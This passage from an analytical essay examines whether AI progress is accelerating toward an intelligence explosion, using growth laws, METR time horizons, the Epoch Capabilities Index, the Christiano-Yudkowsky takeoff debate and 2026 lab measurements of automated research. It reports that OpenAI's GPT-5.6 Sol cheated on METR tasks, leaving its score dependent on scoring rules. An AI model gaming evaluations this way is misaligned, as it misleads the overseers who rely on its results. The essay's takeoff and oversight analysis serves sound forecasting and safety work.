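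Li and colleagues make the same connection, opening their analysis of automated AI research with von Foerster's forecast and observing that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. They also report a sign that companies have begun to turn money into research labour. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers.

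According to this reply, the failure of 1960 doesn't rule out a future explosion, because the old acceleration ended for a specific reason that doesn't apply to machines. If Kremer was right that more researchers produce faster progress, a new supply of researchers should speed it up a great deal.

It doesn't support any of the dates, however. The population record contains no information about when AI will be able to replace researchers, so the closeness of 2027 and 2029 to some current forecasts of an intelligence explosion is not evidence for those forecasts. The repaired loop would also have a different exponent. For population it was about 1, and two thousand years of growth seemed to confirm that value. The central estimate for AI software is 0.39, and it is much less certain.

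The new link can also break if extra AI labour stops producing a proportional increase in research progress. Demographers could see the old link weakening in the birth rate within a few years of 1960, decades before the total population fell behind the formula. AI forecasters don't yet have such a direct measure. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI's figure counts the hours agents run, not the useful research they add, and that the company was also buying more computing power at the time.

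## Telling accelerating AI progress from steady progress

Forecasters have no direct measure of how much useful research AI labour adds, so they look for acceleration in the record of AI capabilities. But early on, when a forecast would be most useful, an accelerating curve looks much like a steady one.

The next table compares the central hyperbola, which has an exponent of 0.39 and reaches infinity after 16.7 months, with an exponential that starts at the same pace.

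| Share of the wait that has passed | Months | Hyperbola | Exponential | Hyperbola divided by exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 4.2 | 2.09 | 1.90 | 1.1 |
| Half | 8.3 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Three quarters | 12.5 | 35 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Nine tenths | 15.0 | 370 | 10 | 36 |

A quarter of the way to the blow-up date, the exponential and the hyperbola differ by only 10%. By halfway, forecasters can notice the gap, but only if they know the starting pace, which in practice they have to estimate from the same data. An exponential that starts slightly lower and doubles every 3.2 months, instead of every 4.5, stays within 8% of the hyperbola for the first half of that time. Nine-tenths of the way to the blow-up date, it is too low by a factor of 16.

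### How soon an ideal observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculate how much data an observer would need to tell accelerating progress from steady progress under very good conditions. In their model of random improvements, the average wait for the next improvement stays constant under steady progress and shrinks by a fixed percentage each time under acceleration. The observer records a set number of waits and then decides whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

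| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Total gain by then | Average time taken (months) | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in small steps, the observer can recognise an explosion while most of the wait is still ahead. But if it comes in doublings, the observer can't tell until software has improved 512-fold, when 0.9 to 2.8 months are left (5% to 95% range).

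The number of observations needed grows fairly slowly as the improvements get smaller. After k improvements, the accelerating process has sped up k times while the steady one has not changed, so later waits between improvements are much more informative than early ones. The total evidence from n waits grows roughly as n³, so if each improvement speeds up progress by only half as much, the observer needs about 1.6 times as many observations. Small improvements also arrive more often, which is why 130 of them take less time than nine doublings.

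All of this assumes that the observer knows the starting pace and the exact strength of the acceleration, that the acceleration begins with the first observation, and that the observer sees every improvement as it happens. Nobody studying AI has data like that. Li and colleagues estimate, without a proof, that an observer who didn't know the starting pace would need about 1.6 times as many observations. For doublings, that is about 14, which would leave about two weeks.

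If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of observations is enough, because a weak enough acceleration looks the same as none. The error rates also hold only if the observer runs the test once. Repeating it after every improvement would create more chances for a false alarm, so the observer would need a stricter standard of evidence.

Unlike the observer in this model, real observers can look at the causes of progress, such as spending on chips or AI's contribution to research, as well as the timing of improvements. But the usual evidence for acceleration is a curve drawn through test results.

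### METR's time horizons

The best-known of these curves comes from the evaluation group METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes.

To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

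An agent with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some two-hour jobs. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. The human times are for capable newcomers, who would take longer than people already familiar with the project.

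The horizon has grown very quickly. With the task suite that it introduced in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record, which begins in 2019, and 130.8 days since 2023. Those rates correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold and sevenfold a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives a recent doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, and these horizons for individual models:

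| Model | Release | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7 to 10.4 | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3 to 13.6 | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 60.6 | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9 to 11.6 | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1 to 12.8 | 54 minutes |
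| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5 to 55.1 | 3.1 hours |

From the first row to the last, the 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold in about five months, which would mean a doubling time of under three months. But the intervals for the models in those two rows overlap. Although their errors partly cancel in a comparison because both models attempted the same tasks, the pace over such a short period is still very uncertain.

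The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 is five times the central estimate. In the comparison at the start of this section, the hyperbola doesn't reach five times the exponential until three quarters of the wait has passed. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and reported that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

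The main problem is a shortage of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If an agent completes nearly all the tasks, researchers can tell that its horizon is long but can't measure it accurately.

Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. At a doubling time of 129 days, the difference equals about 19 months of progress. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but R&D World reports that the interval around that figure ran from 13 hours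 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

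AI research also requires work that a computer can't check. A steady or accelerating trend on tasks that a computer can check may therefore overstate how quickly AI is approaching full automation of AI research.

### Errors that bend the trend

Some measurement errors hardly matter for detecting acceleration. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

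The errors that matter are those that affect long tasks differently from short ones, because they can make steady progress look accelerating or accelerating progress look steady. ErnestScribbler could not test, for example, whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the trend in horizons would look slower than it is.

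METR's change of task suite produced much stronger evidence of acceleration. On the old suite, the doubling time was 195.8 days over the whole record and 165.3 days since 2023, so the recent trend was 18% faster than the long-run trend. On the new suite, the doubling time over the whole record barely changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell to 130.8 days, making the recent trend 50% faster than the long-run trend.

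A correction in March 2026 had the opposite effect. METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its statistical model, and the fix lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones. METR explained that as models completed more of the task suite, its results were becoming more sensitive to such modeling choices.

The time a task takes humans may also not be the right scale for measuring AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily at most other lengths. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

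An AI system that improved at a constant rate would cross the flat stretch quickly, so its horizon would appear to accelerate. By Metavert's figures, leading models had horizons of about 4 minutes in early 2024 and 15 to 30 minutes by the end of that year. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from the scale. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, from half an hour to many hours.

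Even small errors in the doubling time greatly affect the estimated blow-up date. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Suppose that the last two figures are the doubling times at points exactly one year apart, and that growth is hyperbolic. The doubling time is then proportional to the time left before the blow-up, which would come 2.7 years after the second point.

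The wait would be 4.1 years if the true figure for 2025 were 10% higher, and 1.9 years if it were 10% lower. An error that affected both years equally would cancel out. But a doubling time accurate to within 10%, which is good enough for an ordinary extrapolation, can leave the blow-up date uncertain by more than two years. If the doubling time changed only once, when developers adopted a new training method, there is no blow-up date.

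### Attempts to fit a hyperbola

METR compared several curves with its data up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola. After the release of GPT-5 that August, the LessWrong post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* reached the opposite conclusion. Its author fitted the formula

H = A/(t₁ − t)^q

where H is the time horizon, t₁ is the blow-up date, and q is 1/ε in terms of the growth law. The blow-up date came out as 6 November 2025 with q = 1, 6 May 2026 with q = 2 and 15 November 2026 with q = 3. The last of these is two days after von Foerster's date for the human population, a coincidence that the author enjoyed. All three dates have passed.

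Another user, gjm, found a mistake in the code for the comparison with the exponential. The author had fitted the hyperbola by minimising the squared errors in the horizons themselves, but had fitted the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting logarithms gives every model's percentage error equal weight, so the exponential can miss the newest and longest horizons by many minutes. The author then judged both curves by their errors in the horizons themselves, where those misses count most.

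When gjm fitted both curves in the same way, the exponential was the better fit, with a total squared error of 0.107 compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author agreed and added a correction. The new comparison removes the evidence for a hyperbola but doesn't show that the trend is exponential, because the same few points also lie close to an S-shaped curve and to curves that accelerate much faster than an exponential.

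Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks forecasters should give less than about 5% weight to any superexponential fit to these measurements. He agrees that horizons grew faster in the latest year of data than over the previous five. But the newest models were the first to use large amounts of reinforcement learning, and developers were increasing the computing power for it from a very low starting point. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total budget, its computing power can't grow faster than that budget. Hilton therefore expects the trend to slow towards its earlier pace unless another new method appears.

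He also gives a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. An AI system that trains on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice as much computing power to learn them. If computing power grows exponentially, so should the horizon.

Hilton thinks superexponential growth is fairly likely eventually, once AI speeds up its own development, but he thinks the present curve contains almost no information about when it will start. He suggests using the last year of data to forecast one year ahead and the last five years to forecast five years ahead, with wide margins on the slope.

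A member of the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* timelines model, mostly agreed with Hilton about the data. The group's argument that doubling times will shrink is mainly conceptual. Going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks requires new skills, such as planning and recovering from errors. An AI that could already work productively for a million years would need hardly any new skills to work for ten million. Doublings should therefore get easier over time.

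Hilton replied that a project ten times as large is harder than ten separate projects, because someone has to combine the results. A system that completes million-year tasks 99% of the time would complete ten-million-year tasks less often. The AI Futures author accepted that this counts against a finite-time singularity in the horizon, but found it hard to believe that an extremely capable AI would almost always fail at some task length.

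Horizons of a few hours are a poor test of either position. The conceptual argument that doublings get easier is most convincing for projects that last years, and it is much less clear that it already applies to the doublings from 10 to 20 hours or from 20 to 40. METR (2026) acknowledges a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but notes that there is little data on how strong that growth would be.

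Hilton later described evidence that might change his mind. AI's recent progress in mathematics was so rapid that its horizon there seemed to be growing faster than exponentially. If a careful study confirmed this, it would undermine his assumption that a task's length for humans rises in step with its difficulty for AI. The study would have to account for the computing power used in each attempt, and for companies' tendency to announce the problems AI solves but not those it doesn't. Hilton also noted that Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability had not accelerated over the same period.

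*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking analysis from February 2026, shows how easily curve fitting can produce a date for the singularity. It fits hyperbolas to five data series: scores on a general knowledge test, the amount of AI output a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written with an AI assistant, and the number of research papers about "emergence" (the appearance of unexpected abilities in AI models).

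A hyperbola with a distant blow-up date is almost straight, so the later the date, the better it fits a series that is really a straight line. A search for one date that suited all five series always returned the last date allowed. Only one series, the count of papers about emergence, fitted a particular date better than any earlier or later one, and that date was in 2034. Without that series, the best date was again the last one allowed.

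The author concluded that human attention was accelerating and the machines were not, but the other series are too weak to support the claim about machines. One has only two points, and scores on a test can't rise above 100% however fast AI improves. The check is still useful, and anyone who reports a blow-up date can also report how much worse the fit gets when the date is set ten years later.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

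Individual tests stop being informative once AI systems get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this with a statistical model that uses results from many tests to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each system is. It can therefore place old and new systems on the same scale even if they never took the same tests. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

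The index is roughly logarithmic, like a chess rating, so a straight line on it corresponds more closely to exponential than to linear progress. An upward bend would be a sign of superexponential growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for such a bend in the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. Epoch AI compared eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so the comparison scored each curve on its predictions instead.

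Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. Across those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which appeared in late 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

This is better evidence for a change of pace than for continuing acceleration, because the slope rose only once and the fit does not imply that it will rise again. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact form of growth. For METR's horizons, the test also left out the hyperbola of the standard growth law, in which the horizon itself grows as a power of 1/(t₁ − t). Epoch AI instead used a hyperbola in which the logarithm of the horizon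 grows in proportion to 1/(t₁ − t), so the horizon rises much more sharply as t approaches t₁.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

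Newer results are above even the faster line. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November described this as ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled the score within days.

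Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier pace. If the pace had doubled three months before, the best score would be only 3.5 points above the old trend, so a real doubling could easily be confused with one unusually good model. Two companies reaching the same score makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't show that the pace has changed.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR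 found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A step, a slowdown or an acceleration

A faster trend since 2024 could come from a single improvement in method, the steep middle of an S-curve, or the start of a lasting acceleration.

Every exponential eventually levels off into an S-curve, as people who expect a slowdown often point out, but the early part of the curve contains very little information about when. On the standard logistic curve, a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the matching exponential. For this reason, METR doesn't fit logistic curves to its time horizons. They show no sign yet of levelling off, and tiny changes in the data would produce completely different fitted ceilings.

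Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) collects forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early. United Nations demographers have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and energy forecasters have repeatedly predicted that solar growth was about to stall. In early 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's data and predicted that horizons would soon flatten, but the next model released was well above their curve.

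Alexander advises forecasters to study whatever causes the trend and, if they can't, to fall back on Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is T/(T + t). Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, so the expected remainder is another seven years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

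The rule is a reasonable answer to anyone who assumes that progress must stop soon, but the result depends on which trend the forecaster applies it to. Rapid AI progress overall is seven years old. The faster pace that came with reasoning models is only about two years old, so by the same rule it has about a 50% chance of changing within the next two years. The rule also doesn't indicate whether progress will then slow down or accelerate further.

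Lindy's Law can also fail badly. By 1960, records showed that human population growth had been accelerating for nearly two thousand years. Under Lindy's Law, the chance of that acceleration ending within a decade was 0.5%, yet population growth peaked in that decade. Someone who had studied why families have children might have made a better forecast, which supports Alexander's preference for understanding causes.

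For AI, the best-understood cause of the speed-up is reinforcement learning, which favours a single step over continuing acceleration. Reinforcement learning explains the timing of the speed-up and why it was largest in programming and mathematics. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 analysis, agrees with Hilton that growth will probably slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power, and expected this in 2026 or 2027.

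By December 2026 that slowdown had not appeared in the index or in METR's results on checkable tasks. Either the effect of reinforcement learning is lasting longer than expected, or something else has begun to add to it. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the addition may well come from AI speeding up its own development. However, the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment, and had reported no significant speed-up from AI. An above-trend score can have either cause, so the score alone is poor evidence of a feedback loop.

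Another year of measurements may not settle whether progress is accelerating or steady. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, it will grow about 7.1-fold in a year. If the doubling time returns to its long-run average of 196.5 days, the horizon will grow 3.6-fold. If growth is hyperbolic, starts at the 129-day pace, and would reach infinity in three years, the horizon will grow about 11-fold in the first year.

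The steady and hyperbolic forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5, while the upper end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is more than six times the lower end. Results from several models would reduce the uncertainty, and METR's longer tasks should help. A return to the old pace would be somewhat easier to recognise, because it would leave the horizon at half the level of the steady forecast. But even with a year of good data and a blow-up only two years away, a forecaster could be unable to tell from the curve that progress was accelerating.

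## The years before AI research is fully automated

Test results may not reveal acceleration early enough, so forecasters also look at the share of AI research that AI already does. The waiting times calculated from the growth law all start at full automation, and the period before that may be longer and much harder to predict.

### Adding the two waits together

Suppose that full automation is 2 to 12 years away and that an explosion follows 1 to 2 years later, with every value in each range equally likely and the two waits independent. The explosion is then 3 to 14 years away, or 8.5 years on average. The wait for full automation makes up 82% of that average and 99% of the variance in the total wait.

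The 90% range for the explosion is 4 to 13 years from now. A forecaster who learned that the explosion would come exactly 18 months after full automation would still have the same range, but one who learned instead that full automation was exactly seven years away could date the explosion to within a year.

The near-term chance of an intelligence explosion also depends on the time until AI research is fully automated. In this example, the chance of an explosion within five years is 15%. Halving the time from full automation to the explosion would raise it to 23%, while halving the time until full automation would raise it to 50%.

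The argument from acceleration is right that the date of an intelligence explosion depends mostly on how long the early period lasts, before AI research is fully automated. Uncertainty about this period therefore makes the date uncertain too. Most of the period is also still in the future, so nobody can measure it yet.

The example favors the argument by assuming that an explosion comes 1 to 2 years after full automation. With the central value of β and software initially improving at 15.4% a month, that requires a returns ratio r between about 1.27 and 1.54. The evidence allows a much wider range, so the wait after full automation may add considerable uncertainty.

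### How partial automation shortens the wait

AI doesn't have to do all of the research before it speeds up progress. Suppose that full automation requires as much progress as human researchers would make in four years. AI takes over their tasks in step with that progress, so it does a quarter of the work once a quarter of the progress is complete. It also works ten times as fast as people do. When AI does a share x of the work, a project that used to take a year takes (1 − x) + x/10 years, so progress runs at

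pace = 1/(1 − 0.9x)

times its original speed. The total wait is the sum of all the small steps, each divided by the pace at that point:

4 × ∫₀¹ (1 − 0.9x) dx = 2.2 years

| Years from the start | Share of the work AI does | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 29% | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 48% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 2.2 | 100% | 10 |

If AI had contributed nothing until it could do everything, the wait would have been four years. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in 2018 with the phrase "slower takeoff means faster progress", where "takeoff" means the transition to AI far beyond human ability. In a slow takeoff, AI becomes useful gradually, so at every stage before it can do everything, it has more effect on research than in a sudden takeoff. Even a slow takeoff can be quick, as in the table, where AI takes over the last quarter of the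 tasks in about ten weeks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this comparison assumes a fixed distance to the threshold. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also think the most powerful AI is further away. Someone who accepted the calculation above but thought eight years' worth of progress remained would expect a wait of 4.4 years, which is longer than the wait in the sudden version with four years' worth of progress remaining.

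The argument from acceleration also applies before full automation, because partial automation already speeds up research. If automating the first tenth of the tasks took four more years' worth of progress than assumed, full automation would arrive 3.8 years later. The same error about the last tenth would delay it by only seven months, because AI would already be doing most of the work. A forecaster might therefore badly misjudge how much progress the hardest research tasks require and still come close to the right date.

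That works only if progress speeds up as AI's share rises. If a shortage of computing power, or of people to check results, limited progress to twice its original speed, the extra difficulty in the last tenth would add two years instead of seven months.

### Two models of the transition

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy builds a forecasting model from this mechanism. The model estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. Davidson measures AI by its "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe feedback loops in which more capable AI automates more tasks, which attracts more investment and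 speeds up the design of chips and software. The added investment and faster design then make AI more capable.

The largest AI systems of 2022 took about 10²⁴ operations to train. Davidson's starting estimate was that AI that could do every cognitive task would take about 10³⁵, and that AI that could do 20% of them would take between one and nine factors of ten less, most probably around four. In his model, effective compute at first grows about tenfold a year, so a gap of four factors of ten would take about four years to close without feedback. With feedback, the central result was about three years, followed by AI far beyond human level within another year.

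In the median scenario, AI can do all cognitive tasks in 2043 and hence 20% of them around 2040, so about 18 of the 21 years from 2022 pass before AI reaches the 20% level. Davidson expected investors to "wake up" to AI around 2034 and start spending much more. But by the figures that Ho and Whitfill use, OpenAI's spending on computing was already growing 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025. The wake-up date was therefore off by about a decade, which is about three times as long as the step from 20% to 100%.

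Davidson was also very unsure how long that step would take. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives this century, he gave the step about a 10% chance of taking less than three months, 25% of less than a year, 50% of less than three years and 80% of less than ten. He expected AI research to take longer to go from 20% to 100% automated, because AI would already be doing more than 20% of AI research by the time it could do 20% of tasks in the whole economy.

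In 2022, Ege Erdil used the hyperbolic law to study the same transition, measuring AI by the value of what it produces. In his model, the growth exponent ε starts below zero and gradually rises above it as AI takes over more of the work.

In Erdil's simulations, the world economy typically grew by 30% to 70% in the year before the singularity. He was 95% confident that AI would have a large effect on economic growth years before the singularity. But the simulations depend on how quickly ε rises, and Erdil found far too little data to estimate that. The model explains why the transition might be visible in advance, but it can't be used to predict when the transition will happen.

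Erdil also found that the earlier AI can replace human researchers, the longer it then tends to take to reach the singularity, because it has a smaller economy to draw on. When he used the forecasting site Metaculus's earlier dates for the arrival of such AI instead of his own, his median for the remaining wait rose from three months to a year. In the example of 2 to 12 years, this link would narrow the overall range slightly, to between 4 and 13 years if the shortest wait for full automation always came with the longest wait after it.

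### Whether the years before would look different

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected an intelligence explosion, but in September 2021 they argued about what people would see before it. Christiano expected smooth acceleration with plenty of visible precursors, while Yudkowsky thought AI capabilities might jump from modest to overwhelming with little sign of it in the trends.

Christiano's view draws on economic history. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists how long world output took to double, from 1,000 years for the doubling that ended in the year 1000 to 15 years for the one that ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years and the one after that was taking longer, so his list also shows that acceleration stopped for decades.

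His main argument about AI doesn't depend on that record. Developers will probably build an AI system that is mediocre at improving AI before they build one that is excellent at it, and they will use the mediocre one because even mediocre help is valuable. AI will overtake human researchers when its contribution equals theirs. If AI could drive progress much faster than people at that point, it would have overtaken them sooner. Progress should therefore be only moderately faster at that point than before.

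Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of progress a year and AI's contribution doubles annually. Three years before AI's contribution equals theirs (the crossover), AI adds an eighth of a unit, so progress is 12.5% faster than with people alone. The speedup grows to 25% a year later, 50% the year after that, and 100% at the crossover. Christiano expected the efficiency of AI to double about every year with human researchers and about every six months once AI did most of the work. He then imagined the next doubling taking three months, with each later one taking half as long as the one before, which would put the singularity about a year after the crossover.

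Yudkowsky answered that small changes in a feedback loop can have enormous effects. In a nuclear pile, each fission releases neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of those neutrons that cause another fission. With a factor of 0.9, one neutron leads to a total of ten, and with 0.999, to a thousand. Above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. He agreed that a mediocre self-improving AI would come before an excellent one, but thought it might come only a month or an hour earlier.

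The nuclear comparison is weaker for AI software than it looks. Each generation of a chain reaction takes a fraction of a second, so crossing the threshold has an immediate effect, but AI development cycles take months. In the growth law, the corresponding threshold is r = 1, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 45 months whether r is 0.999 or 1.001, with a difference of only about ten days between the two.

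But Yudkowsky had a second argument, which the growth law doesn't address. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans build nuclear plants and spacecraft. He argued that a fairly small change in design must have produced a very general ability, and that AI developers might come across a similar change. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, so it could miss steps that AI companies would take as early as possible because they are trying to build useful systems. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would find every valuable step, citing the Wright brothers, who succeeded with a tiny share of the money spent on transport at the time.

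A smooth growth law can't settle whether AI progress will jump suddenly, because it assumes that no such jump occurs. The disagreement is about whether a large, well-funded field can overlook an idea that would cause one.

### What each side predicted

Christiano predicted that in the years before an explosion, AI would gradually become more valuable in many industries, investment would grow very large, and AI would noticeably speed up AI research before taking it over. His standard test of a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He gave about a 30% chance that it would not.

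Yudkowsky thought economic output could stay on trend almost until the end, because regulation and slow institutions would keep early AI from changing the economy much. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if AI coding tools stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. His position is therefore compatible with both an ordinary decade and an explosion that begins next year.

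Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on that would resolve before the end. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and reported that Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

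In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Under Christiano's terms, Yudkowsky earned one "bit" of credit because he had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit. Christiano had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

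But the result is weak evidence about whether progress is smooth or sudden. Christiano had warned that few people were working on automated theorem proving, so even a jump there would be little evidence about crowded fields. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The medal therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers chose.

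Christiano's forecast is better evidence about dates. He expected fairly predictable progress but gave only an 8% chance to something that happened within four years. Expecting smooth acceleration doesn't by itself tell a forecaster when AI will reach a particular ability, and fully automating research depends on many such abilities.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

AI companies now publish measurements of some of the precursors that Christiano expected. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's research and development that its AI model Claude led. That share was 26% in August.

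IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI-led" level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

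In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it, but none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. A small measurement error couldn't explain a rise this large, although the models that rated the work belong to the same family as the models being rated. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor these figures.

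OpenAI counts 3.1 workdays by its coding agents for each workday by its researchers. Google DeepMind looked at the pace of its progress and found no significant speed-up. DeepMind's finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's 26%, because AI can take over a lot of work without speeding up progress much.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Even so, the company thought that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, though the speedup was significant.

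METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Even people with access to the company's private data therefore can't be sure whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Outsiders know less because METR's separate assessment contains redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to avoid helping other developers speed up.

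### From a share of the work to a speed

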